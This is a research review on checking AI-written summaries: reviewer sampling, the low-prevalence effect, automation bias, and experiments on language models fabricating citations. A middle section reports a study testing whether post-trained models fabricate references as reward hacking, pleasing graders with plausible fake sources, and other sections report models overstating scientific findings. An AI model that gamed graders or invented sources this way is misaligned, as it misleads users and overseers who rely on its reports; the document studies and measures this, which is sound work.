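Reviewers can do better by choosing what to check. If they can pick out a tenth of the summaries that contains 40% of the errors, they will remove 12 errors instead of 3. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches a rule of this kind. Students check every reference a model generated from memory, but only a 25% sample of the information a tool extracted from papers it retrieved. Even perfect checking of a random 25% leaves three quarters of the errors, so sampling at that rate makes sense only where errors are already rare or minor.

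### What a sample is good for

Sampling is much better at measuring errors than at removing them. If a share $e$ of summaries are wrong, the chance that $n$ random summaries are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 perfect checks find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. In Lijo's example, it would take 352 error-free drafts to show that the error rate is low enough to stop checking.

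The guarantee is weaker when reviewers miss errors. If they detect only 60% of errors ($d = 0.6$) and find none in the sample, the upper bound on the error rate becomes roughly $3/(n \times d)$. After 100 checks, that is 5%, which barely rules out the error rate in the example above. If they find 3 errors in 100 summaries, the best estimate is $3/0.6 = 5$ errors per 100, but the 95% range runs from about 1% to 14%. Organisations therefore need to know what share of errors their reviewers miss before they can interpret the results.

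Errors found in a sample can also prompt a wider review. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. Reviewers who check 100 summaries and detect 60% of errors would now find about 9 errors instead of 3. If they review everything whenever they find 7 or more errors, they would catch this change about 80% of the time. With the error rate still at 5%, about 3% of samples would cause a false alarm. The full review would remove about 90 of the 150 errors, compared with 9 if reviewers checked only the sample. If reviewers also trace the errors to a cause, such as software that misreads tables, fixing it would prevent similar errors in future summaries.

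### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but the rate may fall as errors become rarer. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

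The total number of misses can still fall as targets become rarer. At those rates, screeners checking 1,000 bags would miss 35 of the 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of the 10 targets at 1%. Improving an AI system can therefore make each human check less effective and still leave fewer errors in the text.

The rarest targets are the hardest to find. In a search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong dates may still miss an invented quotation if the system almost never produces one.

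Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates two possible causes. Each item gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong, and the reviewer objects if the impression is stronger than a threshold $\theta$. Wrong items give an impression that is stronger by $s$ on average, with normally distributed noise around it:

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(s - \theta), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi(-\theta)$$

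$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 2$ and $\theta = 1$, a reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly objects to 16% of correct items. If the threshold rises to 1.75, those figures fall to 60% and 4%. The reviewer can still distinguish errors from correct items equally well, but needs more evidence before objecting.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly raise their threshold for reporting one. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

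Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The remedy depends on the cause, since shorter sessions might help a bored reviewer but would do less for one whose threshold is too high.

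The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. An organisation could imitate this by planting known errors among the summaries, which would also let it measure how many errors checkers catch. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this idea and found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond having two people screen each image.

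Higher stakes help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reported that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. So warning people that errors are serious may not make up for their rarely seeing one.

### Automation bias and complacency

The low-prevalence effect occurs even when people search without advice. When a machine has already given an answer, they may also defer to it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful searching and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* explains that this bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a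 doctor makes a commission error by accepting a wrong dose in an AI summary, and an omission error by overlooking an allergy because the summary left it out.

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, so failures go unnoticed. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* links it to automation bias, since both involve reduced monitoring and attention. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the task manually. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is about to end.

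Checking a reliable system less often is not necessarily complacent. In Lijo's model, a reviewer should spend less time checking as the error rate falls, and should eventually stop. To establish complacency, researchers have to show that people check less than the error rate and the stakes justify. The comparison with manual work is stronger evidence, because the people in it did worse with the automation than without it.

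### Doubts about applying this to text

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, so professional experience does not seem to protect people from it. But their work is visual search, in which people usually know what the target looks like. Someone checking a summary has to compare the meaning of two texts, and a wrong number looks like any other number. Some misses in search experiments also happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. This is less likely when a reviewer spends minutes on a document.

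Errors in AI summaries may also be too common to produce a low-prevalence effect. Most low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. An error rate of 5% per claim falls in that range but, as calculated earlier, can leave 40% of ten-claim summaries with an error. Errors would then be rare for a reviewer who judges claims one at a time but not for one who judges whole summaries. The experiments don't show which rate would set a reader's expectations.

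People who review summaries also seldom learn whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned this after every trial. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories. As clear examples become rare, people start to count borderline ones. Reviewers of a very accurate system might likewise begin to flag harmless wording as errors, which would waste time but would not make them miss more errors.

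The older vigilance research that informs the idea of complacency often used brief signals that an observer who looked away would miss, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. This limits how well it applies to summaries, which stay on the screen, so a reader whose attention lapses can go back. Rereading helps less with omissions, because the missing fact appears only in the source and nothing in the summary indicates where to look.

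## Model experiments where the AI must cite from memory

Models that cite from memory often invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes an early test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Every prompt in that test called for a literature review, so those rates don't show the effect of a citation requirement. To measure that effect, researchers have to ask the same model the same question with and without the requirement.

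### The same questions with and without a citation request

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did this with 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, and a third concerned real works that few others cite. The rest had no correct citation, so any reference given as the answer had to be fake. Each model answered every question four times, with a different ending each time:

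- a bare question, with no added text
- a citation request, for at least two academic citations in a standard format
- permission to abstain, which told the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed
- a length request, for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

Naboulsi used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because some developers publish them at several stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The main analysis covered twelve published stages, called checkpoints, from two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2. Three were base models and nine were post-trained. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake. Answers that cited nothing counted as not fabricated.

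| Estimated share of answers with a fake citation | Bare question | Citation request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which statisticians call an interaction. Part of this difference arises because the base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, which hardly counts as greater accuracy. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%. With these included, the interaction fell to 41.5 points, but the rise in post-trained models stayed at almost 40 points. That rise is more useful because chatbots run on post-trained models.

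The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi checked citations with database searches and an AI judge that could search the web, and labelled a sample of 150 by hand. In that sample, about a fifth of the citations that the searches and AI judge flagged as fabricated were real, and they missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones. Errors of that size probably don't explain a rise from 34% to 74%.

### Longer answers and more citations

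A citation request might increase fabrication just by making answers longer, since longer answers have more room for references. The length request, included to test this, raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models to about 45%, 28.4 percentage points below the rate with the citation request.

Under Naboulsi's original plan, the gap is only 12.6 points. That plan accepted a citation as real if the database search returned a match, but 8 of 20 such citations checked by hand were fake. Naboulsi then had the judge recheck every accepted citation that could change the result. Answers to the citation request had the most of these citations, so the correction widened the gap. The corrected gap is probably closer to the truth, and both gaps are well above zero.

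However, the gap may not exist in every model. In a pilot with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, both requests increased fabrication, but the length request increased it more.

The citation request also asked for at least two citations, and an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fake one. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the interaction had an odds ratio of 6.75, where 1 would mean no effect. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced it to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from models giving more citations, not from each citation being more likely to be fake.

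The results also depend on the type of question. These are the shares of answers with a fake citation across all twelve checkpoints:

| | Bare question | Citation request | Permission to abstain | Length request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Rarely cited works | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| No correct citation | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

The citation request did the most harm on well-known works, where the model had the best chance of getting the reference right. This may be because a single famous case or paper answers the question, and the model invents a second to provide the two requested.

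Giving the model permission to abstain reduced fabrication for every type of question, but it also made the model cite less often. The share of answers with a fake citation fell from about 34% with the bare question to about 11% with permission to abstain. The share that cited something and had no detected fake also fell, from about 34% to 21%. The permission prompt didn't ask for citations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt requires citations and also lets the model decline.

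Naser's prompts come closer to that combination. Naser asked for at least eight papers but told each model to cite only papers it was confident existed, and all ten models still produced fake citations. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many citations as most of the others and had the lowest fabrication rate.

### Why post-trained models fabricate more

Naboulsi set out to test whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. During post-training, human or automated graders may prefer answers that look well sourced. If they don't check the references, a fake one raises an answer's score as much as a real one.

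On this account, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for rarely cited works. A model is unlikely to remember them, so an honest answer would often admit this, while an invented reference would look better to a careless grader. The prediction failed because fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for rarely cited ones, where it went from 5% in base models to 57% after the last stage of post-training. The twelve checkpoints gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

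Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers. This fits poorly with the idea that models learned to fabricate by pleasing graders, because that training comes later.

Naboulsi acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. A model that has learned to follow instructions will give two citations when told to, whether or not it remembers any. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to distinguish this from reward hacking. The distinction matters to developers, who could respond to reward hacking by checking references before rewarding them, but the risk for someone writing a prompt is the same either way.

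Two more tests support parts of the reward-hacking account without settling it. In one, a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations scored post-trained answers higher than base-model answers 86% of the time. This tendency almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so such a grader would reward the number of citations. In the other, Naboulsi looked for traces of fabrication in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one fake and one real citation, a simple classifier ranked the fake as more suspicious 89% of the time. Software might therefore be able to flag fakes as a model writes them, although this doesn't show that the model knows they are fake.

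### Differences between models and requests

Naser audited ten commercial models, without search, on 101 topics in four academic fields, and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. The share without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of those citations were probably real works with garbled details. Naser's software scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a database record, and accepted scores of 80 or more. Of the citations it rejected, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Another AI model looked up 75 citations in that range on the web and found that 71 were real. If all citations in that range are counted as real, the fabrication rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%.

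All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones. The fabrication rates were 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are well above the 42% for all citations, probably because the overall figures include replies in which the model picked papers from a supplied list instead of recalling them. If so, each model's overall rate understates how often it fabricates citations from memory, at least by the strict matching rule.

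Recent papers are harder to cite from memory because models recall best what appears most often in their training text. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how particular demands affect references from memory. Four models answered 144 questions under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for a paragraph with five citations. A date limit restricted these to a range of publication years, while a breadth demand asked for eight citations across three or four approaches to the topic. A further version told the model not to claim access to its training documents, which had little effect, and the last version combined all three demands. The table gives the share of citations that the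 researchers' software could match to a real work:

| | Baseline | Date limit | Breadth demand | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 12% | 48% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 4% | 0.8% |

The date limit did great damage even though fewer than 3% of citations fell outside the required years. An editor who checked only the dates and format would have noticed almost nothing wrong. All the ranges ended in 2025 and most were short, with a median of five years, so the result applies mainly to recent work. A limit to the 1990s might do less harm.

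The demand for breadth helped Claude Sonnet and hurt the two open-weight models, perhaps because Claude has memorized more papers. The average number of confirmed references in Claude's answers rose from about 1.9 to 3.8, but the number of unconfirmed ones also rose, from 3.1 to 4.2.

The software left between 36% and 61% of citations unresolved, but not all of these were fake. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of them by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. The comparisons between instructions are more reliable than the percentages themselves. They show that the type of citation requirement matters, but not whether having one is better than having none, because every version asked for citations.

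### Fabricated references and unsupported claims

A model that gives no references cannot fabricate any, so the count of fabricated references can only go up when a prompt asks for them. A higher count doesn't show that the rest of the text got worse, which is an important objection to using these results against citation requirements.

Suppose an AI summary contains ten claims, two of them wrong. When asked for citations, the model adds five references, two of them fake. If the claims stay the same, the text now contains four errors instead of two. If the request also makes the model more careful, so that only one claim is wrong, the text contains three. Fake references rise from zero to two in both cases, even though the claims are more accurate in the second.

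In Naser's control group, the prompts didn't ask for references, and the instructions prohibited citing papers, authors or references. The models gave no references in 3,030 replies, and Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication. But this result doesn't show whether the models would cite references unasked if they were allowed to.

The objection applies less to Naboulsi's experiment, because its bare questions did not forbid citations. Naboulsi's totals imply that at least 70% of the post-trained models' answers to those questions cited something, probably because many questions were about particular papers or cases. The totals also imply that, among the post-trained models' answers with any citation, at most about 56% contained a fake when the question was bare and at least about 77% did when the prompt asked for citations. So the request did more than add citations to answers that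 would have had none, though much of this increase could be due to the larger number of citations per answer.

Naboulsi's results still don't show whether the claims were true. The original plan included a category for real works that don't support the claims they are cited for, but the category stayed empty because the judge was told only to decide whether each work existed.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) is the only one of these studies to report on both reference errors and unsupported claims. Davis and Mahmoud had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without constraints, the typical error was an unsupported claim rather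 than a fabricated citation.

This suggests that a citation requirement replaces one kind of error with another. If so, some of the new errors are easier to catch, because a reader can look up a reference in a database in a minute, while a claim without a source may take much longer to check. But a fake reference may do more harm if nobody looks it up, because it makes the claim beside it look verified.

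But the evidence for a tradeoff is thin, with only 36 documents from four systems, an average of nine per system. Davis and Mahmoud used an automated search of academic databases, which can show that a reference is invalid but not that a claim is unsupported, so the result about references is probably more reliable. The finding may also describe each error type's share of the total rather than its count. For example, if every document had ten unsupported claims and no other errors, and the strict instructions added six fake references to each, unsupported claims would fall from 100% to 62.5% of errors even though their number stayed the same.

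None of these experiments measured whether asking for citations changes the accuracy of text written from memory. A direct test would have models write the same summaries with and without a citation request, and would then check every claim against independent sources. There is some reason to expect a difference, since *OmniTrace* (2026) found that asking a model for citations lowered its accuracy on questions about videos it had been given.

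### Citations that are already in the prompt

Other experiments put citations in the prompt and don't require the model to cite anything itself, so they aren't evidence about citation requirements. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presents AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts, in which the model reads a claim attributed to a source and responds to it. The paper reports that these citations make models less accurate.

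An earlier dataset, FalseCite, also puts the citation in the prompt. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*. It pairs 82,000 false claims with made-up attributions. One prompt reads "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998". With randomly chosen attributions, GPT-4o-mini's rate of false responses rose from 24% to 64%. Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, two older and smaller models, also did worse. The rates came from an AI judge that was right only 75% of the time on a separate test and was sometimes misled by the fake sources.

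Khurana and colleagues also included true claims and real citations. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models. When a true claim came with a fake citation, error rates rose by 3 to 22 points in all seven models. Fake citations to obscure journals had about as much effect as those to prestigious ones.

When the claims were false, fake citations reduced errors in Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, increased them in Phi-4 and both Gemma models, and made little difference in DeepSeek. This weakens FalseCite's conclusion that fake sources lead models to accept falsehoods, at least for some newer models.

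Khurana and colleagues interpret the result for true claims as models denying correct facts because of a citation. But their AI judge gave each response a single yes-or-no label, so some of the increase may come from responses that accepted the claim and repeated the fake source. Either problem could affect someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a document with bad references, but these results don't show what happens when a user asks the chatbot to cite its own sources.

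### Newer models and search

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Naboulsi tested models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and Naser left out the largest commercial models and reasoning models. Newer models may well cite more accurately from memory, but progress has been uneven. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45% in GPT-4o-mini to 11% in GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting near matches as real shrinks both changes but doesn't reverse either.

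Search helps more, because the model no longer has to recall the reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that systems that look up references in databases consistently fabricate fewer of them. But in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models with web search still fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited.

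A citation request also changes less when a product cites by default. *Sources of Truth* (2026) added "List your Sources" to English questions about mental health, and the average number of citations rose only from 16.6 to 19.9. Nearly all of the increase came from ChatGPT, while Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave about as many citations as they did without the request. Naboulsi's 40-point rise is therefore a poor guide to the request's effect in a search product.

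Comparisons between search products don't show what would happen if the same model had to cite more or less, because models from different companies differ in many ways besides how often they cite. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told six models to cite their sources and found no clear relation between how often they did so and how accurate they were. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of AI research agents, companies whose models gave more citations had lower factual accuracy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that even models given relevant passages answered some questions from memory, and usually attached a citation anyway.

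## Model experiments where the AI cites documents it has been given

Models that cite from memory often invent references. When a model has documents in its prompt, the main risks are that it misstates what a document says or cites one that doesn't support the claim.

### How often summaries misstate their source

Leading models from early 2026 still wrote less faithful summaries than people did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. On average, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Prompting the models to correct their own work did not remove the human advantage.

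The paper's four claim-checking methods also gave the human summaries higher scores, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. If those scores are roughly the share of claims that the methods could verify, the models made about 4 to 13 more unverified claims per hundred than the humans did. This gap doesn't show either error rate, because a gap of 6 points could mean 2% for humans and 8% for models, or 20% and 26%. The methods also checked claims against outside evidence, not the summarised text.

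*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often AI summaries draw broader conclusions than the original scientific texts, using 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A typical change was from "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective", according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Six of the ten models exaggerated systematically, and Claude was the most accurate. In a direct comparison, the chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human writers to generalise too broadly.

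The 73% figure is the top of the range for three of the worst models, so it isn't a rate for AI summaries in general. It also doesn't mean that 73% of those summaries were false, because a change of tense could count as an overgeneralisation.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the models became nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise. This result is a reason to test a prompt's effect before relying on it, although the instruction was not a citation requirement. Citations may also do little about this kind of error. A reader who opens the source for "the treatment is effective" will find a trial in which the treatment worked, and may not notice that the trial covered only one group of patients. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest asking for past-tense reports of what a study found, which targets the problem more directly.

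### The benefit of documents and the benefit of citing

Products usually add search and citations together, as WebGPT did. A fair test has to separate their effects. If $A$ is the accuracy of the answers, then

$$A_{\text{docs, citing}} - A_{\text{memory}} = (A_{\text{docs}} - A_{\text{memory}}) + (A_{\text{docs, citing}} - A_{\text{docs}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents, and the second is the effect of citing them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory, 85% with documents, and 82% with documents and a citation requirement. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the citing system with a 22-point gain, but the documents added 25 points and the citation requirement took away 3.

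Saxena and colleagues kept the citation requirement and varied the retrieval. On FEVER, a test of finding evidence for or against short claims, adding a retrieval step raised the citation score of a model that cited as it wrote from 27% to 77%. Retrieval affected the score more than the choice of citation method did. However, the score measures only the citations, not the accuracy of the text. In the prompt without retrieval, the researchers also told the model to use numbered source sentences, so the gain may come more from finding the right passages than from having documents at all.

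### The same task with and without citations

To measure the second bracket, researchers have to give a model the same documents and vary only the citations. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, came close to this with 1,000 tasks in English and Chinese, including summaries of 200 government reports. Each model did every task twice, once with citations to numbered sentences and once without any. The researchers removed the citations, and GPT-4o rated the remaining text for accuracy and completeness against a reference answer. The table shows average ratings out of 100:

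| | All tasks, no citations | All tasks, citations | Summaries, no citations | Summaries, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 | 61.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 65.9 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 70.8 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 52.1 | 62.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 | 68.3 | 60.4 |
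| *Trained for the task:* | | | | |
| LongCite-8B | 67.6 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| LongCite-9B | 65.6 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 59.6 |

All seven ordinary models did worse when they had to cite, by an average of 5 points across all tasks and 8 points on summaries. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which had not prepared them to write in this format. The citing prompt also included a worked example and a number before every sentence of the source, and these additions may also have affected the results.

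In the last two rows, by contrast, the models scored higher with citations. The researchers trained two small models on 44,600 questions and answers with citations, and comparison models on the same material without citations. After reading the answers, they concluded that the models trained with citations located evidence better and covered long documents more evenly, because the sentence numbers showed which parts they had already used. The comparison models were weak at summaries, though, and LongCite-8B's 63.0 with citations is about the same as the 62.1 that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored without them.

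None of these studies counted the false claims in summaries written with and without citations. The ratings above are the nearest substitute, but they combine accuracy with completeness. A model that cites its sources gets a lower rating if it leaves out three of a report's main findings, even if everything it states is correct.

Better citations don't necessarily come with better answers. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LongCite-8B further to choose better citations. Its citation F1 rose from 73.8% to 77.9%, but its answer rating barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. Zhang and colleagues reported a higher answer rating, 71.7, for the same model before this extra training. Using 69.6 instead reduces LongCite-8B's advantage over its comparison model from 4 points to 2.

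Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, found that ordinary training on answers with citations made a small Llama 3 model's answers less correct than those of a version without citations. They suggest that citation markers interrupt the writing patterns a model learned earlier. A marker is normally an arbitrary number, so they replaced its internal representation with the average representation of the words in the cited document. Compared with ordinary citation training, this raised average citation F1 from 32.8% to 53.2% and correctness from 22.1% to 24.3%. However, correctness fell from 16.0% to 13.8% on questions with many right answers.

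Correctness in that study is the share of expected answers or facts that a response contains, so a lower score can mean more omissions without any more false statements. The tests used short passages, usually five per question. The LongCite researchers believe that sentence numbers help a model keep track of a long document. If so, the numbers would help less with short passages, which might explain why similar training had opposite effects.

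Citing produced large gains in a third comparison. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, describe FullCite, which requires a document name and an exact quotation after every claim. On BioASQ, a test made up of biomedical questions, average scores were almost 20 points higher with the best version of FullCite than without citations. On yes/no questions, the score rose from 39% to between 64% and 82%, depending on the version.

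This improvement is hard to credit to citations because the scores without them were so low. The yes/no score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". A system that answered yes every time would score between 33% and 41% if 50% to 70% of the right answers were yes. The models without citations did no better than that, so something else may have gone wrong with them. Other questions were scored by how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer, and quoting the source could raise that score. In ExpertQA, a test covering 32 fields, citations made almost no difference on questions that called for a summary (17.5% without them, and 16.6% to 17.6% with them).

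### Citing while writing, after writing or before writing

A system that cites while writing is given numbered documents or sentences in its prompt. The model writes a claim, adds the number of a source, and moves on to the next claim. Earlier citations become part of the text the model is continuing, so they can affect what it writes next.

To cite after writing, the model first writes a complete answer without citations. For each sentence, the system then searches the documents for similar passages, and a model decides which to attach. Attaching sources doesn't change the text, so it removes no errors. The system can reduce errors only if it also rewrites or deletes sentences it finds no support for.

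In the third method, the system first selects passages as evidence, and the model then writes from those passages alone. This makes each claim easy to trace, but the answer will probably miss anything important that the system didn't select.

Zhang and colleagues tried all three with GLM-4. These are the results for summaries of government reports:

| | Citation F1 | Rating of the summary |
|---|---|---|
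| No citations | – | 65.9 |
| Citing while writing | 87.1% | 59.4 |
| Citing after writing | 82.8% | 65.9 |
| Selecting sentences first | 91.1% | 29.0 |

The method with the best citation scores produced by far the worst summaries, so an organisation that judged systems only by those scores would have picked it. The method gave the model about 40 sentences from each report, chosen for their similarity to the user's request. A request such as "write a one-page summary" has little in common with a report's main findings, so the selection probably missed many of them.

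Having a model select evidence before it writes doesn't always improve its citations or correctness. Yu and colleagues tested a method called "Attribute First, then Generate", in which the model selects content, plans its sentences and then writes them one by one. With a small Llama 3 model, this method had an average citation F1 of 23.6% and correctness of 10.9%, compared with 35.3% and 22.1% when the model was simply asked to cite.

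Saxena and colleagues compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards on four datasets, and recommended the second method for most high-stakes uses. Two librarians judged that every claim had adequate support in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of answers with citations added during writing. But on two of the datasets, the systems that cited afterwards added sources to existing sentences, while the others had to generate or rewrite the sentences. Some of the 9-point difference may therefore come from who wrote the sentences rather than when the citations were added.

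The automatic scores show a tradeoff between citation score and coverage, the share of expected citations that appear in the response. On FEVER, the most advanced method of citing while writing had a citation score of 94% and coverage of 27%, compared with 77% and 74% for the most advanced method of citing afterwards. The 27% is puzzling, because the same method had a recall of 88% and the paper defines recall in nearly the same way as coverage. Neither approach was always faster. On ALCE, a set of general questions, citing while writing took 17 seconds with the advanced method and citing afterwards took 6, but with ordinary retrieval the times were 6.5 and 9 seconds.

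The advanced method of citing afterwards drafts an answer, looks for evidence, and then attaches and checks citations. Yu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same method, and it did worse than a simple citation prompt, so its advantage may depend on the model, the version and the scoring.

FullCite adds exact quotations, and Yeginbergen and colleagues tested three ways of getting them. The first just asks for them in the prompt. The second constrains the model as it writes, so that within a quotation it can produce only words that continue a passage in the document. The third lets it write freely and then replaces inexact quotations with the closest matching passage. The researchers call this "post-hoc", although the model has already chosen its sources while writing. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B against lists of the right documents and passages:

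| | General questions: document | General questions: passage | Biomedical questions: document | Biomedical questions: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% | 13% | 58% | 6% |
| Constrained | 75% | 55% | 43% | 17% |
| Corrected afterwards | 81% | 62% | 49% | 24% |

Both stricter methods found the right passage more often, but on biomedical questions they found the right document less often. For the other model, Gemma 3 12B, correcting quotations had the opposite effect on those questions, raising the document score from 37% to 43% and lowering the passage score from 29% to 21%. In every row, the models found the right document more often than the right passage, so a reader who follows a link may still have to search for the evidence.

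A strict format can also stop a system from answering. If a model failed to produce a valid quotation after several attempts, FullCite replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. This happened for about 40% of the general questions. Refusing to answer can prevent errors, but it can also withhold correct answers.

### Post-rationalised citations

A model can cite a document that supports a claim but did not influence it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the claim and influenced it. One test they suggest is to add an irrelevant document to those the model is given. If the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

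Their abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure comes from an experiment with one model, Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The researchers gave it real search questions and five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then ran the question again to see whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

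| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document already cited for something else | 55% |
| Relevant document not cited before | 57% |

So the 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the most favourable condition. The experiment didn't measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

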